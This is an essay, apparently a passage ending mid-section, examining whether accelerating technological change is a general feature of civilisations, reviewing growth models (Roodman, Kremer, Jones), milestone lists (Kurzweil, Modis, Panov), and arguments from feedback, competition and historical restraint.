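# Is accelerating technological change a general feature of intelligent civilisations?

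## What would it mean for acceleration to be a general feature of civilisations?

Technological acceleration is the tendency of technology to change faster as time goes on. Human history shows it plainly over long spans. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings surely took millennia. Some writers think any large, connected population of intelligent beings would accelerate like this, on any planet and whoever its inventors were. Others think humanity's acceleration was luck. Still others expect the decisive speed-up to come from a single project, such as one laboratory's self-improving AI.

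Only one technological civilisation is known, and one case cannot show how often technological change accelerates across civilisations. That case is also not a random sample, because only a history with a good deal of technological change contains anyone who asks about it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories produce observers. The record on Earth would look the same even if a million other planets held toolmakers who never got past the hand axe.

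Statistical modelling does not solve this problem. Roodman, an economist, fitted a growth model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE, then used it to simulate history repeatedly from the same starting point. In one simulation the economy took off before 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not done so by 5000 CE. The estimated chance that it would never take off was 1 in 100 million. This is weaker evidence that take-off was bound to happen than it seems, because Roodman had to set the model's parameters from the one history we have, in which the economy did take off.

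### Measuring technology

Economists use "technology" to mean the knowledge of how to make and do things. Roodman's example is the know-how behind a smartphone, as opposed to the phone itself. Technological change is change in that stock of knowledge. There is no unit for measuring it, so researchers measure something else and hope that the two change together.

For most of history, population is the usual stand-in for the level of technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, justifies this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that people multiply until income per head falls back to a fixed level, so the number alive reflects what their technology can support. In Kremer's model, if land accounts for a third of the value of output, population grows three times as fast as technology. Population stops tracking technology in this way once people grow richer and have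 fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote, but it would be odd to conclude that technology slowed to match. Income per person would be a worse guide to the early period, because living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years while technology and population both grew, which is the starting point of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999).

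Total output, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, remains a usable measure after birth rates fall, and Roodman prefers it as a sign of a society's capacity to innovate. But nobody kept national accounts in 10,000 BCE, so his figure for that year, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person, an estimate of bare subsistence. Before about 1800, an output series is mostly a population series in different units, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

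Modern output figures have a different fault, which is that they measure new kinds of goods poorly. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, traced the cost of lighting back to Babylonian times and found that conventional price indexes understate growth in the output of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Output also rises when a poor country adopts machines invented elsewhere decades ago, even though this adds nothing to the world's knowledge.

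Astronomers tend to measure civilisations by their energy use. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked them by the power they consume, and Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts humanity at 0.73 on a version of the scale where each whole step means ten billion times more power. Humanity's consumption has grown less than fivefold, from Kardashev's 1964 figure of 4 trillion watts to about 19 trillion in 2025. Gurses calculates that the energy a computer needs for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of roughly 500 billion since 1950, and an energy scale misses nearly all of that improvement. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilisation that wastes its power gets the same rating as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computation. Energy use per person in the United States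 has declined since 1979, which Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, takes as a sign that a civilisation may feel little pressure to climb the scale. He calls the scale crude but sees no obvious better one.

The remaining method is to count inventions, which seems the most direct but is hard to do in practice. One encyclopaedia printed in 1949 listed tinned food among the seven greatest inventions, alongside writing and the control of fire, and a plain count would give all three the same weight. Anyone counting must also decide how to treat duplicates, since two people who independently devise the same thing perform two acts of invention but make only one addition to knowledge. A rising count may also hide a decline in the importance of each item. Corbet cites Park and colleagues (2023), who argued that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time.

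### Exponential growth and faster

Call whichever stand-in one chooses *y*. A single equation, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces to Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, covers the main possibilities:

growth rate = *s*·*y*^*B*

The growth rate is a percentage per year, *s* is a constant that depends on the units, and *B* measures how strongly size (*y*) feeds back into growth. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, so the growth rate stays fixed and every doubling takes the same time. If *B* is 1, growth is hyperbolic, so the growth rate rises in proportion to *y* and each doubling takes half as long as the last. In general, doubling *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, and the next doubling takes 2^−*B* times as long as the one before.

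Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 0 | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no limit |
| *B* = 0.5 | 1,000 years | 707 | 500 | 354 | about 3,400 years |
| *B* = 1 | 1,000 years | 500 | 250 | 125 | 2,000 years |

With *B* = 1, the doubling times shrink as 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … years, so *y* doubles infinitely many times within 2,000 years and becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. Any *B* above 0 produces one, and a smaller *B* only postpones it. From a starting size *y*₀, the singularity occurs at time *y*₀^−*B* / (*sB*).

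Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before the predicted date, which von Foerster and colleagues put at 13 November 2026 for population. Roodman interprets the infinity as marking the point where something the equation leaves out starts to matter, perhaps the time inventions take to spread or the supply of natural resources.

Growth can also speed up forever without a singularity. This happens if the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of *y* instead of a power of it. Starting from *y* = 2, if the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 585, 415 and 322. The doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so *y* stays finite at every date. Roodman finds this "double exponential" pattern in an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee. Evidence that growth has been speeding up is therefore not enough to show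 that it was heading for a singularity.

Kremer's simple model has a *B* of 1 for human population, and he finds that it broadly fits most of history. Roodman estimates a *B* of 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. In the discussion under Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman argues that what matters is whether *B* is above 0, not the gap between these numbers. He is right, because the size of *B* depends on which stand-in for technology one measures. If population grows three times as fast as technology, a *B* of 1 for population is a *B* of 3 for technology itself. That kind of conversion doesn't change the sign of *B*, but converting to a logarithmic index like the one for energy can. Power that grows by a steady percentage adds the same amount to the index every year, so growth seems to be slowing when measured by the index.

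Garfinkel doubts even that *B* is positive. When he fitted much the same equation to population figures up to 1700, the plausible range for *B* was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. He added that the early data are too poor for this result to mean much either.

The word "acceleration" can also cause confusion. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, models a civilisation's technology as growing at a constant percentage and calls that constant the "rate of technological acceleration". Each year's gain is bigger than the last in absolute terms, but the doubling time never changes, as with a bank account at fixed interest. People dispute whether technology accelerates in a stronger sense, where the percentage rate itself rises. Garrett's figures for Earth do show this, with the doubling time falling from about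 100 years before industry to 25 in the late twentieth century and 5 in the early AI era.

### How general is general?

The strongest version of the claim is that nearly every civilisation accelerates. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, asks what follows "if this sort of trajectory is universal". This version allows civilisations to move at different speeds, and Garrett expects growth rates to vary widely with biology, culture and deliberate choices to hold back.

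The claim requires a definition of "civilisation", and the choice of definition can make it empty without anyone noticing. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed, and notes that many foraging societies kept stone-age techniques until they met the modern world. If those societies count as civilisations, Earth alone provides apparent counterexamples to the universal claim. If they don't count because a civilisation must have cities and metallurgy, then part of the acceleration is true by definition.

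A conditional version avoids this by stating what acceleration requires. The usual candidates are a large population whose members can learn from one another, records that outlast their makers, and enough spare resources for some people to do things other than find food. Technological change should accelerate in societies that meet these conditions and stagnate in the rest. A foraging band that lacked them and kept the same stone tools therefore supports the claim, provided that the conditions were stated before anyone looked at the outcomes. Human history can also test this version, because it offers many societies to compare but only one planet.

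The claim that acceleration was a rare accident can mean two things. It may mean that the conditions for acceleration seldom arise, perhaps because language or farming is an improbable step. This is compatible with the conditional claim, which is only about what happens once the conditions are in place. Or it may mean that societies with all the conditions usually fail to accelerate anyway, and that Europe or China or Earth as a whole had some further luck. This second meaning contradicts the conditional claim.

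Each of these versions also needs a time span. Corbet argues that technology everywhere reaches a plateau because the same physics limits everyone, and he offers this as an unexciting explanation for why astronomers have found no other civilisations. His claim is compatible with universal acceleration, since a civilisation could speed up for ten thousand years and then level off. Garrett accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, rising quickly and then flattening, and that physical limits may eventually stop growth, but he thinks new curves keep starting before then. He and Corbet disagree about how much growth comes before the plateau.

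### One project or many minds

Whether acceleration is general is a separate question from where it happens within a civilisation. On a distributed account, runaway change comes from many interacting minds, none of them indispensable, while on a project-centred account it starts inside one project, which pulls far ahead of everyone else.

Writers often treat the two questions as one, partly because "singularity" has several meanings. In its loosest use, a technological singularity is a period of change too fast for people to follow or predict. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought that use the word, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

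The accelerating change school, associated with Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can forecast when particular technologies will arrive. The event horizon school comes from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Its core claim is that a future with minds smarter than ours would differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting a superhuman mind's choices would take a mind at least as intelligent.

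Yudkowsky placed himself and the statistician I. J. Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.99, one improvement leads to about 100 in total before the process dies out, whereas at 1.01 the expected total keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

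Yudkowsky complained that the schools' strong claims conflict, even though their core claims support one another. Someone might try to describe 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That would contradict both of the other schools, because Vinge thought no such forecast was possible and Good thought progress would become faster than the old curve predicts.

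Accelerating change roughly corresponds to the distributed account, and the intelligence explosion to the project-centred one. The correspondence is only rough because the feedback loop in Good's argument could run inside one laboratory or through thousands of firms that buy one another's tools. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on "local versus distributed intelligence explosions".

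Whether acceleration is universal and whether it depends on a single project are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. Every civilisation might accelerate through the work of millions, with no inventor ever mattering much. Or every civilisation might eventually build a self-improving machine, with the first project to do so leaving the rest behind each time. Earth's take-off might instead have been a fluke, which could have needed no particular person or firm once it was under way, or could end in a single laboratory. Garrett's equation for alien technology would be the same in all four cases, because it includes a growth rate but doesn't specify who produces the growth.

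Several kinds of evidence bear on one question or the other:

- Long time series of population and output can show whether growth on Earth sped up, and whether it did so smoothly or in jumps. They come from one planet, and the early figures are partly guesswork.
- Societies that lost contact with one another for thousands of years are the nearest thing to repeated trials, and so the best test of the conditional claim.
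- Repeated inventions, where people with no knowledge of each other arrive at the same device or idea, show how replaceable any one inventor was. They say less about whether a whole society would have accelerated.
- Other worlds could supply the missing cases. So far they have supplied silence, which Garrett and Corbet explain in opposite ways.
- The pattern of AI progress bears most directly on the project-centred account. A leader whose advantage keeps widening would support it, and rivals who keep arriving at the same abilities a few months later would count against it.

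## Who holds that acceleration is universal, and on what grounds?

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. He later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

Adams extrapolated from a trend on one planet, which gives little reason to expect the same trend on another. Anyone who thinks civilisations in general accelerate needs a reason that would apply whoever the inventors were, and several writers have offered one.

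### Tools that make better tools

The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claims that exponential growth is a feature of "any evolutionary process", which would include alien technology.

His argument starts with feedback. An evolving process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, as when engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on the old ones. In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. Any particular method eventually runs out of potential, but then a new method replaces it and growth continues.

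Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Computing had moved through five methods in that time, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law described only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and another method to replace them.

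This is double exponential growth, so it never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil accepts this, and uses "the Singularity" to mean a period when growth is finite but looks infinite to people with unimproved brains. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

The argument is weakest on the change from one method to the next. Kurzweil says that a new method takes over, but gives no reason why one must exist or arrive in time. Five successive methods in computing are a good record, but few other technologies have improved as steadily. Airliners got faster for decades, then settled just below the speed of sound around 1960. Concorde, the obvious successor, stopped flying in 2003.

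Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has made a related objection for years. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) agrees that new S-curves follow old ones, but argues that together they form a larger S-curve, which also flattens. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries. But the number of stable elements is fixed, and nobody knows whether the number of possible inventions is also limited.

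Modis is not very good at locating ceilings either. In 2005 he calculated that internet use in the United States would level off at 72% of the population, and Fisher and Severini put the figure at around 92%. An S-curve looks like an exponential in its early stages, so early data are almost no help in predicting how high it will go. When Modis fitted an S-curve to two thousand years of world population, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people. A population curve for the years since 1900 had clearly begun to bend by the 1980s.

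### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of charts in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. They show the time between successive major events in the history of the universe, life and humanity. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. One central chart used data collected by Modis, who draws a very different conclusion from it.

Modis gathered 302 events from more than a dozen timelines. They fell into clusters, which he reduced to 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledges the weaknesses of this material. Only one timeline, the astronomer Carl Sagan's, covered the whole period with dates. Modis had to date another himself, a third consisted of his own guesses, and one came from a biology professor's class assignment.

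The way he turned dates into amounts of change is a bigger problem. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all the milestones were equally important. This gives:

change = constant / time to the next milestone

The formula gives a larger value for change whenever milestones are closer together. Nobody measured how much the first flowering plants or the printing press changed anything. The chart contains only dates, so its result depends on which events people chose to list.

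If someone lists three great events from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, three from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present. A chart of the events will then show acceleration even if the true rate of change never varied. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500.

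Modis himself raised the possibility that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern, after a woman told him that Facebook belonged on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years will have heard of it. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) answers in part that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker defence of the older part of the list, which includes the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans. Those milestones follow our own family tree, which naturally gets more detailed as it gets closer to us.

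Writers in "big history", which treats the cosmic, biological and human past as one story, have made similar lists. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), the Russian physicist Panov listed 19 transitions from the origin of life to the information revolution. Each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before, so a phase of 1,000 years would be followed by phases of about 375, 140 and 53 years. Even an endless series of phases shrinking at this rate has a finite total length, and Panov's series converges on 2004, give or take 15 years. Graeme Snooks, an economic historian, had proposed a factor of 3 in 1996.

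Panov admits there is no exact way to choose the transitions. The factor also depends on how many he lists. If he had split every phase into two in the same proportion, the factor would have been 1.63.

Panov also ran the series backwards, and it implied that the chemistry leading up to life took 5 to 7 billion years. Evidence from Earth left less than 0.2 billion years for it. He concluded that most of this chemistry had happened on older planets and that life had then spread through the Galaxy. He offered this as a hypothesis, which could be tested by checking whether life throughout the Galaxy shares the same basic chemistry. Still, the obvious reading is that the series failed the first time anyone checked it against evidence from outside the list.

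The best argument for the lists is that they agree. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports that Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow worked from different sources, and that neither knew of the other's list. The lists are far from identical: a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time* counts 27 milestones in one and 20 in the other. Korotayev nevertheless found that almost the same equation fits both. For Modis's list it is:

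milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Panov's list gives a singularity date of 2027 instead of 2029. The growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the curve goes to infinity at a finite time, so Kurzweil was wrong to call his own chart exponential.

The agreement makes it unlikely that either man adjusted his list to get the curve, but both were looking back from about the year 2000 and could have shared a bias. Korotayev finds it very sensible that his equation gives roughly one transition per billion years two billion years ago, one per hundred million years 200 million years ago, and so on down to one per century around 1800. Fading memory would produce the same pattern, so even his extremely close fit (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect) doesn't show whether the acceleration is real. Old lists might, because great events chosen by someone in 1800 should still point to a singularity in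 the 2020s if the acceleration is real, but to one around 1800 if it comes from memory.

Data that the list-makers didn't choose are more useful. In a set of slides, Korotayev (2022) cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that world population grew about 2.8-fold between each of Panov's transitions and the next in the human era. This suggests that the later transitions mark something real, although early population figures are rough and the data don't cover the billions of years before humans.

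Even people who accept the lists disagree about what comes next. An exponential fitted to Modis's 28 milestones predicted five more by 2021, and Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, saw none of them. He preferred a bell-shaped curve, which put the next milestone in 2033. He then counted AI as a milestone in 2023, ten years before that date. His revised list, for which ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 candidate events, puts the next one around 2050. Modis thinks we are at the top of the curve and about to start down, but the fitted peak comes after the last milestone he can assign a value to, so he has no data from the downward side.

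Korotayev also expects a slowdown, and interprets the singularity date as the point where it begins. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner puts the peak in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

### The universe as an embryo

The futurist John Smart argues from biology. In a 2021 essay on the website Centauri Dreams, he distinguishes evolutionary processes in living things, which are experimental and hard to predict, from developmental ones, which converge on the same result each time. For example, we can easily predict that a child will grow up and grow old, but not what the child will think. Smart believes that the universe develops too, so civilisations would pass through the same stages despite differing in countless details. He thinks accelerating change is an especially obvious one of these stages.

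Some cosmologists have speculated that universes reproduce, which could explain why a universe would develop. Selection could then favour universes that reliably produce complexity, much as it favours embryos that reliably turn into adults. Reproduction is a large assumption, because there is no evidence of a second universe.

Even if this is true, we would still have to know which features are developmental. Biologists can work this out for embryos because they have seen many, and can separate what always appears from what varies. We have seen only one technological civilisation, so its acceleration might be something such civilisations normally develop or something that varies among them. Smart concedes that "we still don't have a science of that acceleration".

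Alex, a reader of the essay, objected that embryos with serious defects die early, which makes development look more reliable than it is. Smart replied that his point was that organisms become more stable as they mature, because their regulating systems improve. He may be right about organisms, but the objection is a good one for civilisations, since a planet where development failed has nobody on it to consider the question.

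Alex also asked about the fall of Rome, from which western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover. Smart answered that it was not much of a fall for the wider human network, and that phases of order and experiment alternate. If the fall of Rome can count as normal development, it is hard to think of any history that would count against the theory.

Smart also proposes, in what he calls the transcension hypothesis, that acceleration leads advanced civilisations everywhere to turn inward instead of spreading through space. He suggests that they build smaller and denser technology with ever more power to simulate, until they live in something close to a black hole, where they may be able to meet all the others that did the same.

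This partly matches what has happened on Earth, where the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen enormously. But humanity's total power use has risen over the same period, because people built a great many computers once they became small and cheap. Miniaturisation doesn't seem to stop a civilisation from growing outward as well.

Since the hypothesis covers advanced intelligence everywhere, a single old civilisation spread across many stars would refute it. Confirming it is much harder. Smart would predict a silent sky, but an empty galaxy would be silent too. Better evidence would be a set of young civilisations whose radio signals all stopped at about the same stage of development. Astronomers have found no signals from other civilisations so far, and if they did find this pattern, they would still have to show that the civilisations hadn't died out.

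### Intelligence as the aim of culture

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy and former chief historian of NASA, argued in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003) that most alien civilisations may now be machines. His "intelligence principle" holds that preserving and improving knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, so a culture that can improve intelligence will do so. He added that other civilisations may be millions or billions of years older than ours, which gives even a weak tendency time to take effect.

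A civilisation that can increase its intelligence will not necessarily do so. Intelligence is one good among many, and people stop wanting more of a good once they have enough. Modis observes that nobody wants a thinner pocket calculator any more, and that the cleverest people are not generally the richest or the most powerful. Humans have also had a crude way to improve their intelligence for thousands of years, the selective breeding they use on dogs and horses. In the twentieth century several governments adopted eugenic laws, partly to raise intelligence, and later repealed them.

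Dick could fairly answer that people prefer to improve intelligence through schools, books and computers, which avoid the cruelty. But this makes the principle very easy to satisfy, because it sets no rate of improvement. A culture that founded one good school every century would be improving intelligence without accelerating.

### Competition

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that competition would keep work towards superhuman machines going even if every government were terrified of them. In his view, the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance in automation are so great that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge had already called a technological singularity inevitable in 1983, but Fisher and Severini note that he brought in competition only ten years later.

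The argument from competition holds only if there are rivals, each step gives an advantage to whoever takes it, and the rivals can't make and enforce an agreement to stop. Under those conditions, a country that holds back is worse off whatever the others do. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in the argument also strengthens it, because a government that expects someone to build the machine has a reason to build it first.

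Enforcement is the weakest of the three. Vinge asserts that bans fail but says little about why a well-policed one would. It is also uncertain whether rivals would exist on other planets. He speaks of "humans' natural competitiveness", and natural selection probably makes most living things competitive, but a species could still end up with a single government.

Competition also can't guarantee further advances, since it only makes people use the ones they can reach. Vinge saw this, and described a future in which computer hardware stops improving because engineers can't automate the design of such complicated machines. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) suggested that software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware would add the same small amount. He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most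 likely future without a catastrophe.

### Societies that held back

If Dick or Vinge is right, societies should rarely give up a useful technology for long. The best-known counterexample is Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for use in civil wars. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, its government restricted gun-making, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) tells this story, but its title goes too far, since the historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops.

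The case fits Vinge's argument quite well. Guns spread while warlords fought one another, nearly stopped improving when the fighting ended, and began improving again after American warships arrived in 1853. It fits a law of automatic progress much less well, because politics was enough to hold back a whole country's weapons for more than two hundred years.

Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s although the Mongols threatened its northern border. The fleets were expensive and did nothing to keep the Mongols out, so China lost little by giving them up, at least at the time. Nuclear power is a similar modern example. Modis shows that nuclear power's share of world energy rose much faster in the 1970s than the shares of coal, oil or gas had risen, until public opposition slowed it. He sees this as society regulating itself, but a simpler explanation is that countries had other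 ways to make electricity.

Biological weapons went the way Vinge would expect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly expanded its programme.

Restraint seems to last when there are no rivals, or when the technology isn't worth much to the people giving it up. On a planet with many independent societies, one society's restraint makes little difference because the others carry on. A planet under one government would be like Tokugawa Japan without the threat of foreign warships, and it might hold back for as long as that government lasted.

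### How strong is the feedback?

Only two of these arguments identify a cause that could work on any planet. Kurzweil argues that feedback makes progress speed up, and Vinge argues that competition keeps anyone from stopping it. Snooks has a theory much like Kurzweil's, in which the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next, though Panov notes that it gives no quantitative predictions. Panov acknowledges that his own series only describes the dates. Smart argues by analogy, and Dick proposes a tendency that might act slowly.

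Feedback can exist but be too weak to cause acceleration. Suppose each generation of tools lets people work 30% faster, while each new advance takes 20% more work than the last. Every advance then takes about 8% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If the two numbers are swapped, every advance takes about 8% longer than the one before, and progress slows down even though the tools are still getting better. Kurzweil assumes that the tools improve faster than the problems get harder. Economists have tried to find out whether that is true of human inventors.

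## Why would more people mean faster invention?

The number of possible inventors has grown about two-thousandfold since 10,000 BCE, and this affects the pace of invention alongside better tools and harder problems. In Kremer's model, a growing population can make technology accelerate even if no individual gets better at inventing.

### The loop between people and ideas

The model depends on nonrivalry, which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. If a village doubles in size, it needs twice as much bread, but the same knowledge of baking is enough for everyone. Inventing something takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can therefore use all of their ideas.

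The model needs only a few symbols:

- *A* is the level of technology, and *p* is population.
- *Y* is total output, and *y* is output per person.
- *α* measures how much extra workers add to output when the amount of land is fixed. Land's share of output is 1 − *α*, which Kremer puts at about a third.
- *g* is inventiveness, the amount each person adds on average to the yearly growth rate of technology.

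Production comes first. With the quantity of land set to 1,

*Y* = *A* · *p*^*α*, so *y* = *A* / *p*^(1−*α*)

Better technology raises output per person, but population growth lowers it because more people have to share the same land. If *α* is 2/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so output per person falls by 21%.

Next comes Malthus's assumption that income per person always returns to a fixed level, *ȳ*, which gives

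*p* = (*A* / *ȳ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

When *α* is 2/3, the power is 3, so population grows three times as fast as technology. A 26% improvement in technology eventually supports twice as many people at the same standard of living.

The last piece is invention. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, then

growth rate of technology = *g* · *p*

Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of population = *g* · *p* / (1 − *α*)

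Population's growth rate is proportional to population itself, so growth is hyperbolic.

For example, Kremer estimated from long-run population data that each billion people add 0.524 percentage points to yearly population growth. On that estimate, technology grows by about 0.175% a year for each billion people.

| Starting population | Technology growth per year | Population growth per year | Years until population doubles |
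|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.017% | 0.05% | 954 |
| 200 million | 0.035% | 0.10% | 477 |
| 400 million | 0.07% | 0.21% | 239 |
| 800 million | 0.14% | 0.42% | 119 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.28% | 0.84% | 60 |

The bottom row has sixteen times as many people as the top row, but they are no richer, and each of them adds the same amount to the growth rate.

The economist Ester Boserup argued instead that crowding leads to invention because people adopt new methods when the old ones can no longer feed everyone. Kremer objects that people would then try less hard to invent as they got richer, whereas income and the pace of invention have risen together over most of history. His objection is strongest for the last few centuries, since incomes barely rose before then, so population pressure could well have mattered among early farmers.

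### Populous countries that invented little

China and India have had far more people than Britain for thousands of years, but Britain produced more of the important inventions of the nineteenth century. This seems to be evidence against a model in which a larger population alone leads to more inventions.

Kremer replies that ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology mostly invented elsewhere. It had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it had access to the inventions of at least as many people. The *p* in the model is therefore the number of people in contact with one another, even if ideas take centuries to travel between them. This explains how a small country can be rich, but not why a very populous one would add so little to the world's technology.

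He turns to income for that. Suppose people become more inventive as they get richer, in proportion to *y*^*δ*. If a country's population rises for reasons other than better technology, its people get poorer and each invents less. Total invention falls only if *δ* is greater than 1/(1 − *α*), which is 3 in the example, so halving income would have to make each person less than an eighth as inventive. Once the model includes capital, the threshold could be as high as 7.

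A threshold of 3 may be realistic for modern research, even though it sounds extreme, because someone who never learned to read has almost no chance of improving a computer chip. Some countries could therefore have had too many people to be inventive.

The long-run argument still holds. Over thousands of years, population in the model grows because technology has improved, so each person's income and inventiveness stay level. The world therefore becomes more inventive as its population grows, even if the most crowded countries aren't the most inventive at any given time. But this defence means that hardly any comparison between countries in contact could count against the model. Societies with no contact are a better test, and Kremer found that the larger ones ended up with more advanced technology.

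### When discoveries get harder

The simple model quietly assumes that each invention improves technology by the same percentage, however advanced technology already is. The economist Charles Jones thought this was arbitrary and proposed a more general equation, which Kremer also uses:

yearly addition to technology = *g* · *p*^*ψ* · *A*^*φ*

Here *φ* is the returns to existing knowledge. When it is above 0, past discoveries make new ones easier. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) compares this to Newton's standing on the shoulders of giants. When *φ* is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder, just as it is harder to catch fish in a pond that others have already fished. When it is 0, every invention adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The simple model has a *φ* of 1.

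The other exponent, *ψ*, measures the returns to the number of researchers. It is 1 if twice as many people make twice as many inventions. It could be higher, because people in large groups can specialise and learn from one another, or lower, because they duplicate one another's work. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) gives another reason for a low value. In its mathematical model, adding researchers moves the frontier of knowledge faster, so each of them has to spend more time catching up with the others' results.

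Dividing the equation by *A* gives technology's percentage growth rate, *g* · *p*^*ψ* · *A*^(*φ*−1). Population still tracks technology, so *A* is proportional to *p*^(1−*α*). Substituting this in,

growth rate of population is proportional to *p*^(*ψ* − (1−*α*)(1−*φ*))

The whole exponent is the *B* that Roodman and Garfinkel estimated from historical data, so growth accelerates if *B* is above 0 and slows if it is below 0.

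Suppose the population has just doubled. There are now twice as many potential inventors, which multiplies research by 2^*ψ*. But technology must have improved by 26% to support them, and that may have made the next percentage gain harder to find. Growth speeds up if the extra people more than make up for the extra difficulty.

The table shows the exponent when *ψ* is 1. The right-hand column uses a land share of a tenth, which Kremer considers for an economy with capital.

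| Returns to existing knowledge (*φ*) | Exponent if land's share is 1/3 | Exponent if land's share is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −3 | −0.33 | 0.6 |

Discoveries can get quite a lot harder and growth will still accelerate. Kurzweil's argument has a much stricter requirement, because *φ* would have to be above 1 for tools alone to cause acceleration with a fixed number of people.

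Kremer thinks a *φ* above 1 is incompatible with modern growth. Technology alone could in principle have produced the historical pattern, with *ψ* at 0 and *φ* at about 4. But technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and with a *φ* of 4 its growth rate would have become eight times higher, which did not happen. Kremer also finds it implausible that *φ* was 4 for most of history and dropped recently, because modern invention relies more on science and less on tinkering, which ought to make one discovery more helpful to the next.

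### What the model requires of a species

Very little in Kremer's equations is specific to *Homo sapiens*. He also applied his model to *Homo erectus*, starting his data a million years ago, on the grounds that that species invented tools.

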